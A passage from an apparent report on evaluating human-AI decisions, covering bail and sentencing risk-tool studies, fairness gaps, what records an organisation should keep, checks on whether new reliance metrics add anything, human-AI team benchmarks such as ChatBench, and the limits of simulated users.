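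To measure fairness, the evaluator applies the formula to each group separately. This shows how the advice changed each group's errors, but not which group had more errors to begin with. Suppose advice cuts unnecessary bail by 3 points in group A and not at all in group B. The gap narrows if group A had more unnecessary bail before the advice, but widens if group B did.

### What the bail trial found by gender and race

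The counts published by Imai and colleagues also show who got cash bail.

| Share given cash bail | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 20.9% | 16.2% |
| Men | 26.4% | 28.2% |
| White men | 24.1% | 26.6% |
| Non-white men | 28.7% | 29.9% |

The gap between men and women grew from 5.5 to 12 points. The increase has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it could be due to chance. The racial gap among men changed little. The trial had only 400 women, too few to compare women by race.

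These raw rates don't account for possible differences in risk between men and women. Imai and colleagues therefore compare arrestees who would respond to the judge's decision in the same way. "Safe" arrestees would not offend whatever the judge decides, "preventable" ones would offend only under a more lenient decision, and "risky" ones would offend in any case. Their standard, principal fairness, requires equal treatment of men and women within each type.

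Nobody can observe an arrestee's type, because it depends on what would have happened under a decision the judge didn't make. The researchers estimate it by assuming that their data include everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the arrestee's behaviour. That assumption is doubtful, since the judge also read a police affidavit and sometimes heard about the arrestee's job and family. The results were similar when the researchers allowed for some hidden influences, although the estimates for women became much less certain.

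In this analysis, the PSA seemed to make the judge more lenient towards women of every type, so it probably didn't help the judge tell risky women from safe ones. With violent crime as the outcome, the PSA made the judge stricter towards men who were not safe. The gender gap grew significantly for people who were not safe by that measure, but only 109 of the 1,891 cases involved a new violent crime. The PSA had no significant effect on the racial gap among men.

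Ben-Michael and colleagues did not need the assumption about hidden influences, and they found no significant effect on errors for women, men, white or non-white arrestees. This is compatible with the first analysis, which tests whether the judge treated similar people differently rather than whether the judge made more mistakes. Both analyses use interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases.

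### Estimating how the AI would do alone

The PSA never decided alone in the trial, but its recommendation was recorded for every case. When the judge released someone without bail against the PSA's recommendation, the outcome shows whether bail was needed. That remains unknown when the judge imposed bail and the PSA recommended release. These unknown cases made up 9% of the total when judges decided without the PSA and 7% when they had it, so the bounds on the difference between the PSA and the judge are fairly narrow.

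Ben-Michael and colleagues found that, when the outcome was new crime, the PSA alone would impose clearly more unnecessary bail than the judge, both overall and for non-white and male arrestees. The PSA's total error rate was also significantly higher among non-white arrestees. The results for white and female arrestees were unclear. These findings suggest that a bail system run by the PSA might harm non-white arrestees, even though showing the PSA to a judge had no detectable effect on them.

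The preferred system also depends on the weight given to each type of error. Overall, the judge did significantly better than the PSA if one unnecessary bail is counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a crime. Below that ratio, the results were inconclusive.

The same method works for an AI that was not in the trial. Llama 3, an older language model, made recommendations from the PSA's inputs, and these were also harsher than the judge's decisions in every subgroup. It did not get the police affidavit, so the result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the whole file.

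The PSA did poorly partly because its cut-off for cash bail was stricter than the judge's. In the cases where the judge didn't see the PSA, it recommended cash bail for 36% of arrestees, while the judge imposed it on 25%. A stricter cut-off produces more unnecessary bail even if the scores rank people well. To test the ranking, an evaluator has to compare the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate.

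### Comparing strict and lenient officials

Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. This variation can help estimate the missing outcomes. Suppose that in group B a strict judge releases 40% of defendants, of whom 18% are re-arrested, and a lenient judge releases 60%, of whom 22% are re-arrested. The re-arrest rate rises by 2 points for every 10-point increase in the release rate. If that trend continues, the re-arrest rate for a judge who released everyone would be about 30%.

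With this estimate, we can compute the rates missing from the first table. If 30 of the 100 people in group B would be re-arrested and 10 of them were released, the other 20 are among the 50 detained. The court therefore detained 30 of the 70 people who would not have been re-arrested, a false positive rate of 43%. If the same method gives a re-arrest rate of 23% for group A, its false positive rate is 21 ÷ 77 = 27%.

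The method requires that judges get similar cases, at least within the same shift and time period, and that the same line holds at release rates above the most lenient judge's. For group B, the line has to be extended from a release rate of 60% to 100%, so a small error in the slope causes a much larger error in the estimate. The method works best where some judges release nearly everyone in each group.

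In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull applied this idea to New York City. They found that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants remained after accounting for differences in the groups' average risk of misconduct.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges' overrides of an algorithm that recommends release or detention. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. The paper defines misconduct as missing court or being arrested for a new crime.

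For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the researchers estimate how much misconduct would occur if the algorithm instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. They estimate that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm by this standard (standard error 6 percentage points). On average, the judges' choices raise misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points.

With simple bounds, which assume the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, a range too wide to be useful. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and used bounds for the remaining defendants, the share was still at least 87%.

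Their most surprising result is that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, but it is also much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among released defendants, and would have been an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that about 9% of the people they detained would have committed misconduct if released.

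Either the judges often detained the wrong people or the line is slightly off. A 95% interval for the detained group would reach about 20%, above the rate for released defendants. Even so, the result is a good reason not to narrow the bounds by assuming that detained people are riskier.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, about a third of judges had a smaller gap between white and non-white release rates than the algorithm would have had. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy tended to beat it on this measure too, so accuracy and fairness did not conflict here.

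In a survey, the less accurate judges said they gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate ones emphasised mental health, drug use and financial resources. A court could use this finding in training, although the survey doesn't prove that how judges weighed these factors caused the difference in accuracy.

The approach also assumes that judges aim only to prevent misconduct, as the law in this city requires. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes or weighted offences by their cost to society.

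### When the rules or the software change

A policy change can show how advice affects decisions even without a planned experiment. Kentucky has used a formula to assess defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, and later added recommendations to the scores. The economist Alex Albright used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it.

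In an early presentation of the study, Albright reported that recommendations for lenient bail increased its use by 50%. Albright's explanation is that judges are blamed less for a mistake if they followed official advice. If so, a bank could change its officers' decisions by adding the word "approve" to a score they already see, without making the score more accurate.

Albright also found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. This gap is a useful warning sign because it can be measured without knowing outcomes. But it does not by itself show that the judges were wrong, since they may have had other information, and the same score may not mean the same risk in both groups. Studies of this kind also assume that nothing else changed bail decisions at the same time.

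Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing partly to reduce its prison population. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter sentences to those with low scores. These effects largely cancelled out, and they detected no fall in imprisonment or gain in public safety. A 2019 version of the paper also reported that judges followed recommendations for leniency more often for White defendants.

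Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the judges had goals besides preventing crime. For example, a judge may go easier on a young defendant, even one likely to reoffend, because youth makes him less blameworthy. An evaluator who counts every departure from a risk score as an error would misjudge such a decision. Mistakes are easier to measure in bail decisions, where the law sets a narrower goal.

Software faults can also provide evidence, as in a study of a child-maltreatment hotline where a glitch caused the system to show some wrong risk scores (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). Call workers' decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after it was introduced, but workers followed the tool less often when the displayed score was wrong. They apparently used other information to notice that something was wrong. Comparing cases with correct and incorrect scores is valid only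 if the glitch did not mainly affect cases that were unusual in other ways.

Another 2022 study of child-welfare screening, by Cheng and colleagues, compared the shares of calls about Black and white children that led to an investigation. It reported that the gap was 9 percentage points when workers decided and would have been 20 if the algorithm had decided alone. Local officials objected that the comparison was hypothetical, since the tool was never meant to decide alone.

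The smaller gap also doesn't show that the workers corrected the algorithm's mistakes, because reversing 27.5% of its recommendations at random would have had the same effect. The glitch study is better evidence that workers corrected mistakes, though it doesn't show who benefited.

### Hiring, medicine and public benefits

Other decisions have the same problem. An employer sees job performance only for the people it hires, a hospital may find a disease only in the patients it tests, and a benefits office uncovers fraud only in the claims it investigates.

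Angelova and colleagues cite two field results. Hiring managers who more often overrode a job test made worse hires, and giving radiologists AI predictions improved their decisions on average only when they also had contextual information. Both results concern overall decision quality. To learn whether some groups of applicants or patients fared worse, an evaluator would have to repeat the analysis for each group, which takes many more cases.

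### What an organisation has to record

These analyses are possible only if the organisation keeps the right records from the start. For each case, the bank should keep:

- *The AI's recommendation and score*, with the version of the system, even when the officer doesn't see them. Without the hidden recommendations, nobody can estimate how the AI would do alone.
- *What the officer actually saw*, and whether chance decided it. If a fault changes the number on the screen, the bank needs both the displayed score and the correct one.
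- *The information available at the time*, including notes and documents that the AI did not use. Later corrections should not overwrite it.
- *Who decided, when, and how the case reached them.* A comparison of strict and lenient officers is fair only among cases that any of them could have received.
- *The final decision in full*, such as the loan amount, interest rate and conditions, with the reason for any override.
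- *The outcome and its date*, with separate codes for "repaid", "defaulted", "too early to tell" and "never approved". A blank that could mean either of the last two will distort the results.
- *The applicant's group*, where the law allows the bank to collect it, stored where officers can't see it.
- *Every change* to the system, the cut-offs or the rules, with the date on which it took effect at each branch.

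The score, the decision and the outcome also need a shared case number. Angelova and colleagues identified first hearings by looking for a risk score recorded within seven days of the bail date, and had to drop 12,848 cases without one. They also found that 1.4% of detained defendants had a record of pretrial misconduct, probably because of coding errors in the court data. If missing scores or coding errors are more common in one group than another, they can create a false difference between the groups or hide a real one.

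## Checking whether a new evaluation measures something new

Suppose a vendor offers the bank a new "readiness score" for its loan officers. Many new measures of human-AI teams turn out to be old ones under new names, so the bank should check what this one adds. It can do so in five steps:

1. Place the measure on a grid next to existing kinds of evaluation.
2. Check whether its formula uses any information that existing metrics don't.
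3. Compute it on data from earlier studies.
4. Test whether it correlates too closely with existing measures, and whether it predicts anything they miss.
5. Ask whether it would change a choice between two systems.

### Step 1: Place it on a grid

The grid below describes a typical study of each kind. The standard of reliability is what the evaluator compares people's trust or reliance against. Outcomes are real if the decisions affect someone outside the study.

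| Kind of evaluation | What it measures | Standard of reliability | Groups compared | Participants | Task | Time span | Real outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaires | stated trust | none, or a better and a worse system | rarely any | mostly lay people | any | one session | no |
| Stated probabilities | belief that the AI is right | share of right answers | rarely any | mostly lay people | questions with known answers | one session | no |
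| RAIR, RSR and d′ | use of advice | AI right or wrong on each case | rarely any | mostly lay people | choices between fixed answers | one session | no |
| Payoff measures | reward lost | best available choice | rarely any | lay people and professionals | choices with a payoff | one session | no |
| Fairness experiments | gaps in decisions | often none | applicants or defendants | lay people and professionals | hiring, loans, parole | one session | no |
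| Court and agency records | overrides, errors and gaps | recorded outcomes, where known | defendants or families | professionals | bail, sentencing, child welfare | months or years | yes |
| Benchmarks for human-AI teams | joint score | AI's score alone | rarely any | crowdworkers and students | test questions, programming | one or two sessions | no |

The most important gap is the lack of studies that measure trust calibration and group outcomes on the same decisions. The biographies experiment by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl comes close, because it recorded how often people overrode right and wrong advice, and the gender gaps that resulted. But it compared these results with ratings of the AI's fairness, not with people's beliefs about how often the AI was right for women and for men. Court records show which recommendations judges overrode, but not how reliable the judges thought they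 were.

To find the cause of a gap between groups, an evaluator needs data on both how often people correct the AI and how reliable they think it is for each group. Suppose a bank's officers correct half of the AI's wrong rejections in group A and a fifth in group B. If they don't know that the AI is less reliable for group B, the bank should tell them. If they already know, the bank has to look for another cause.

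Such a study needs many decisions. The loan officer's first answer was right and the advice was wrong on 30 of the 200 files, or 15%. An evaluator needs about 250 such cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups when RSR is about 0.80. At 15%, that takes roughly 1,700 files per group, or 3,400 in total, which is 17 officers judging 200 files each. The real number will be higher because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other.

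Other parts of the grid also have few studies. Raees and Papangelis found little work on reliance on generative AI, or on settings where people can contest or change the AI's advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* reports that the few studies of reliance on language models mostly ask people whether a factual statement is true or false.

### Step 2: Check the algebra

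A new name can hide an old formula. On yes-or-no questions, RAIR is the same as H, the hit rate in signal detection theory, and 1 − RSR is the same as F, the false-alarm rate. When an officer disagrees with right advice, her first answer must be wrong, and she can correct it only by adopting the advice. When she disagrees with wrong advice, her first answer must be right, and she loses it only by adopting the advice. The formulas for discernment and the threshold therefore become

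d′ = z(RAIR) + z(RSR)

c = (z(RSR) − z(RAIR)) ÷ 2

Anyone who knows an officer's RAIR and RSR can therefore calculate her d′ and c. These are still useful because they separate discernment from willingness to accept advice, but they add no new information. With three possible diagnoses, RAIR and RSR no longer determine d′ and c, because an officer can adopt wrong advice after a first answer that was also wrong, which counts as a false alarm but does not affect RSR.

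A quick way to check any new metric is to ask whether two officers with identical counts for all eight patterns of right and wrong answers could get different scores. If they couldn't, the metric only summarises those counts. A metric that also uses response times, confidence or the applicants' groups could give them different scores.

### Step 3: Rerun it on old data

A summary of old counts can still correct a mistaken conclusion. For example, Guo and colleagues re-analyzed the hotel-review experiment and found that none of its groups did as well as the AI alone. Before recruiting participants, an evaluator who proposes a new metric should check whether it corrects any conclusions drawn from published data.

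This check requires data on individual decisions, which many studies don't release. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) had to compare simulated people with 15 published averages from an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., because the participants' individual choices were not available.

The evaluator should also run the metric on simulated data that contain no real effect. For the parole study, simulating unbiased people who judge 4, 8 and 16 cases per group would have shown that the absolute gaps shrink by chance alone as the number of cases grows.

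### Step 4: Test what it correlates with and predicts

If the new score correlates almost perfectly with an existing one across officers, the bank can use whichever is cheaper. A moderate correlation is harder to read because both scores contain noise. The evaluator can measure the noise by scoring each officer on two batches of files and correlating the results, which gives the metric's repeatability. Then

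Highest likely correlation = √(repeatability of one metric × repeatability of the other)

Even two measures of exactly the same thing will correlate at only about 0.6 if each has a repeatability of 0.6. The evaluator should compute the two measures on different files, because a lucky guess on a shared file can raise both scores.

A low correlation with the old scores is not enough either, since a random number would also have one. The new score should help predict something that matters, such as an officer's error rate next month, better than the old scores do by themselves. Trust ratings can fail this test. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated language models as more trustworthy than human advisers, but the amounts they gave to charity did not differ between those advised by a model, those advised by a person and those with no adviser.

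### Step 5: Ask whether it would change a choice

Evaluating models with users instead of alone could change which model a buyer chooses. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate when the models worked alone. When people answered with a model's help, GPT-4o's lead fell to 9 points if they could use the model immediately and 5 points if they first answered alone.

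Suppose each point of accuracy is worth $1,000 a month to the bank, and the stronger model costs $10,000 a month more. Based on the models' scores alone, the bank would be $15,000 a month better off with the stronger model, but based on the results with people, it would be $1,000 or $5,000 a month better off with the cheaper one.

### The team-readiness framework

*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, March 2026) proposes 29 measures for the period when people start working with an AI. They cover what happened, how people used the AI, what went wrong and what changed over time. Nineteen of them can be computed from the eight counts alone, and the table gives their values for the loan officer.

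| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Accuracy of the officer alone, the AI alone and the team | 65%, 75%, 72% |
| | Team's gain over the officer and over the AI | +7 and −3 points |
| | Files on which the officer or the AI was right at first | 90% |
| | Regret: this figure minus the team's accuracy | 18 points |
| How did she use the AI? | Right advice followed, right advice rejected | 80%, 20% |
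| | Wrong advice followed, wrong advice rejected | 52%, 48% |
| | Answers changed: all, from wrong to right, from right to wrong | 13%, 10%, 3% |
| | Reliance slope: right advice followed minus wrong advice followed | 28 points |
| What went wrong? | AI-help and AI-harm | 10%, 3% |
| | Missed help: right advice rejected after a wrong first answer, as a share of all files | 15% |
| | Correct ignore: wrong advice rejected after a right first answer, as a share of all files | 12% |

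The other ten need more data:

- *Intervention latency* is the average time an officer takes to confirm or override the advice.
- *Update asymmetry* compares her reliance before and after she sees the AI fail, to find out whether she changes her behaviour on later files or only on that one.
- *Near misses* are high-risk cases in which the AI was wrong but the final decision was right.
- *Rollbacks, escalations and rule violations* are three separate rates. They show how often staff reverse a decision, refer it to someone else, or fail to refer it when the rules require them to.
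- *Calibration gap* is the average distance between her confidence in her final decision, from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 if she was right and 0 if not.
- *Change in slope, retention and transfer* show how the reliance slope changes with training, how much her calibration differs between sessions, and how much any metric differs between tasks or versions of the AI.

Lee connects these measures to three stages of training. In the *Understand* stage, people practise on cases where the AI fails and on examples where a small change in the input reverses its answer. In the *Control* stage, they learn when to follow, check or override the AI. The bank might give officers a card that lists the AI's weak areas, forbid using the AI for certain loans, and let officers adjust a threshold with a preview and an undo button. In the *Improve* stage, the bank uses newly discovered failures to update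 its training and rules.

Each measure comes with suggested remedies. If officers often accept wrong advice, the bank could show them more of the AI's failures or require a second check. If they forget what they learned, it could schedule refresher courses. This link between scores and remedies is the most original part of the framework. Lee describes the measures as a synthesis of existing ones.

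The framework adds records of undoing and escalating decisions to the grid, and follows people over several sessions. It has no measure that compares groups of applicants, though Lee says people should learn where the AI's reliability varies between subpopulations. The bank could fill this gap by computing AI-harm for each group, since an overall rate of 3% could come from 1% in group A and 5% in group B.

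AI-help is algebraically the same as a change from wrong to right, and AI-harm is the same as a change from right to wrong. Someone whose first answer was wrong and whose final answer is right must have changed it, so the formulas in each pair always give the same number. None of the formulas includes what the AI advised, so an officer who notices her own mistake on a second look counts as helped by the AI. Measuring how often this happens would require a comparison group that gets a second look without advice.

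A more serious problem with the reliance slope is that an officer who ignores the AI can score high, even though Lee says that higher values mean better calibration. Before she saw any advice, the loan officer's answers matched the AI's on 100 of the 150 files where it was right and 20 of the 50 where it was wrong. If she had never changed an answer, her slope would have been 67% − 40% = 27 points, so her use of the advice raised it by only about 1 point.

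The calibration gap even rewards overconfidence. Suppose the officer is right on 72% of files and says so every time. Her confidence is perfectly calibrated, but her gap is

0.72 × (1 − 0.72) + 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.40

If she claimed to be 100% sure every time, the gap would fall to 0.28. Squaring the distances, as the Brier score does, removes this reward for claiming certainty. Retention and transfer are absolute differences, so they count an improvement the same as a decline, and an officer who is equally bad in every session gets a perfect score.

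Lee presents no new data, so the framework has not yet gone through steps 3 and 4. Earlier experiments could supply response times, but few would have recorded escalations or reversed decisions. The bank could test those measures itself by checking whether officers who escalate more files later make fewer costly errors.

The framework could change which of two training courses is chosen. Suppose officers are right on 76% of files after either course, but three months later one group is at 75% and the other has fallen to 70%. Ordinary accuracy would reveal this difference if it were measured again after three months.

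### Three other claims of novelty

Henrique and Santos present their calibration distance as a new, objective measure of trust calibration. When each right answer earns one point, the distance equals the number of wrong decisions, so it always ranks two systems tested on the same files in the same order as accuracy does. They note that reinforcement learning researchers call this quantity cumulative regret. Their use of a contextual bandit to suggest whose opinion to trust may well be new, but it is a decision aid, not a measure.

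Campagner and colleagues' influence index only summarises agreement before and after advice. Their confidence-based indices add information, but some were negative where accuracy rose, so step 4 is still needed to check whether they predict something useful.

Daish and colleagues' study of fairness explanations adds to a part of the grid with few studies, because it measures how the explanations affect decisions instead of perceptions. However, its gap measures are not new, and its main result may come from differences in the number of cases.

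### Benchmarks for people working with language models

Most benchmarks test an AI by itself. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. They say developers who test only the AI's own performance will build systems that replace people.

In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a centaur evaluation specifies who takes part, what the person and the AI can see and do, and how to score the result. The proposal treats performance as a function of the AI's computing budget and the minutes of human time. Suppose a bank's team gets 72% of files right with five minutes of human time per file and 74% with ten. Each extra minute then adds an average of 0.4 percentage points. Other researchers already measure what the proposal calls "uplift", the team's gain over the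 person or the AI alone. The new part is showing how that gain depends on human time and computing. The proposal includes no formula for trust calibration or gaps between groups, and the lab says its own evaluations are still in preparation.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring appropriate reliance, along with learning, mental effort and a sense of control. It proposes no measures that compare groups. It also notes that the usual measures of trust need surveys or trained observers, which are hard to use on a leaderboard with hundreds of remote submissions. Developers would have to infer trust from logs, and would first need to check that the logs measure it.

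ChatBench is the most useful existing benchmark for studying reliance. It covers 396 questions and 7,336 conversations, and some participants answered each question alone before they used the AI. With its help, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers, but they also changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. These figures differ from RAIR and 1 − RSR because they include questions on which the AI gave a wrong answer or no clear one.

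ChatBench asks people how confident they are about a question before they try it, not how likely the AI's answer is to be right, so it doesn't measure trust calibration directly. Chang and colleagues report no gaps between groups of people.

A model's accuracy when it works alone can be a misleading standard for measuring calibration in a chat. The researchers looked at over 300 wrong final answers to questions that GPT-4o always got right alone. The model had given the person the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% a wrong one, often because people had left out part of the question or asked a different one. An evaluator using solo accuracy would count all these errors as under-reliance, although most of these people never received a right answer to reject. Trust should instead match the accuracy of the answers each person gets.

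*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested programming with and without AI help. People alone passed 17 of 90 tasks, and people with an AI passed 28 of 90. An AI alone passed fewer than 1% of its tasks, largely because the researchers kept a type of task only if a standard model solved at most 5% of examples and every other tested model at most 10%. The results therefore don't show how much people add on ordinary programming tasks. The models date from 2025, and Luo and colleagues expect future ones to solve some of these tasks alone.

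CentaurEval covers trust only in its participants' feedback. People who trusted the AI's code also tended to trust its explanations, but the researchers did not compare this trust with how often the code was right. All 45 participants were East Asian students or recent graduates, so the sample is poorly suited to comparing users from different backgrounds.

### Simulated users

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to play the user. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to simulate users, using real ChatBench conversations. On new questions, the accuracy of the simulated users correlated with that of real users at 0.63 when GPT-4o was the assistant and 0.65 when Llama was. Without this training, the correlations were about 0.4, and the simulated users made fewer mistakes than real users.

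The simulation is less impressive when compared with a simpler method, which is to use the model's accuracy when it works alone. For Llama, that accuracy already correlated with real users' results at 0.61. For GPT-4o, the correlation was only 0.49, so the simulation added more.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) review the wider evidence in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. In the largest comparison they describe, of 156 experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant with people.

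These are the highest figures across several models, but suppose both held for one model. If 30 of 100 possible screen designs really helped officers, the simulation would show a significant effect for about 24 of those 30 and 58 of the other 70. Of the 82 designs with a significant effect, 24, or 29%, would help, so the bank would do about as well by picking designs at random.

Wang and Hu tested simulated users on reliance itself. In Rel-A.I., people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The published reliance rates cover five subjects and three levels of certainty in the wording. In college mathematics, people relied on strongly worded answers 90% of the time and weakly worded answers 15% of the time.

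The best simulated user in the main comparison missed the human rates by 22.5 points on average. It also missed the differences between subjects by 8.3 points, whereas repeating the experiment with people would give an error of about 3.5 points and assuming no differences would give 4.6. The smallest model looked up every answer, so its error was also 4.6 points, lower than that of the larger models in the same test. An evaluator should therefore check whether a simulated user changes its behaviour at all. One large model ranked the 15 conditions much as people did (a correlation of 0.87) but missed the human rates by about 31 points, so it might help to choose which conditions to test, but not to estimate how much people rely on an AI. All the models were older open ones, and current models may do better.

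Simulated users can also be too easy to work with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, often rated the AI more favourably, and objected less when something went wrong. Objecting less is a serious weakness in a study of over-reliance, which depends on how often people object.

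The evidence on fairness among users is also discouraging. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. The AI's success rate also varied by up to 9 points depending on which model simulated the user, so a gap of that size between two systems could come from the simulator.

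Kulveit and colleagues would use simulated users mainly for early screening and test real people before an AI goes into use. Hullman and colleagues describe a way to combine the two, called statistical calibration. In its simplest form,

Corrected estimate = simulated average on all cases + (human average − simulated average on the cases that both judged)

Suppose simulated officers follow wrong advice in 43% of 10,000 cases. In a random sample of 200 of these cases, the simulated officers follow it 40% of the time and real officers follow it 52% of the time. The corrected estimate for real officers across all the cases is 43 + (52 − 40) = 55%. This is more precise than an estimate from the 200 human decisions alone only if the simulation predicts fairly well which cases will mislead people.

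To study fairness, the bank has to make the correction separately for each group. The real officers' 52% might break down into 45% for group A and 59% for group B, while the simulated officers treat both groups alike. A single correction would then give 55% for both groups, but separate corrections would give 48% for group A and 62% for group B.
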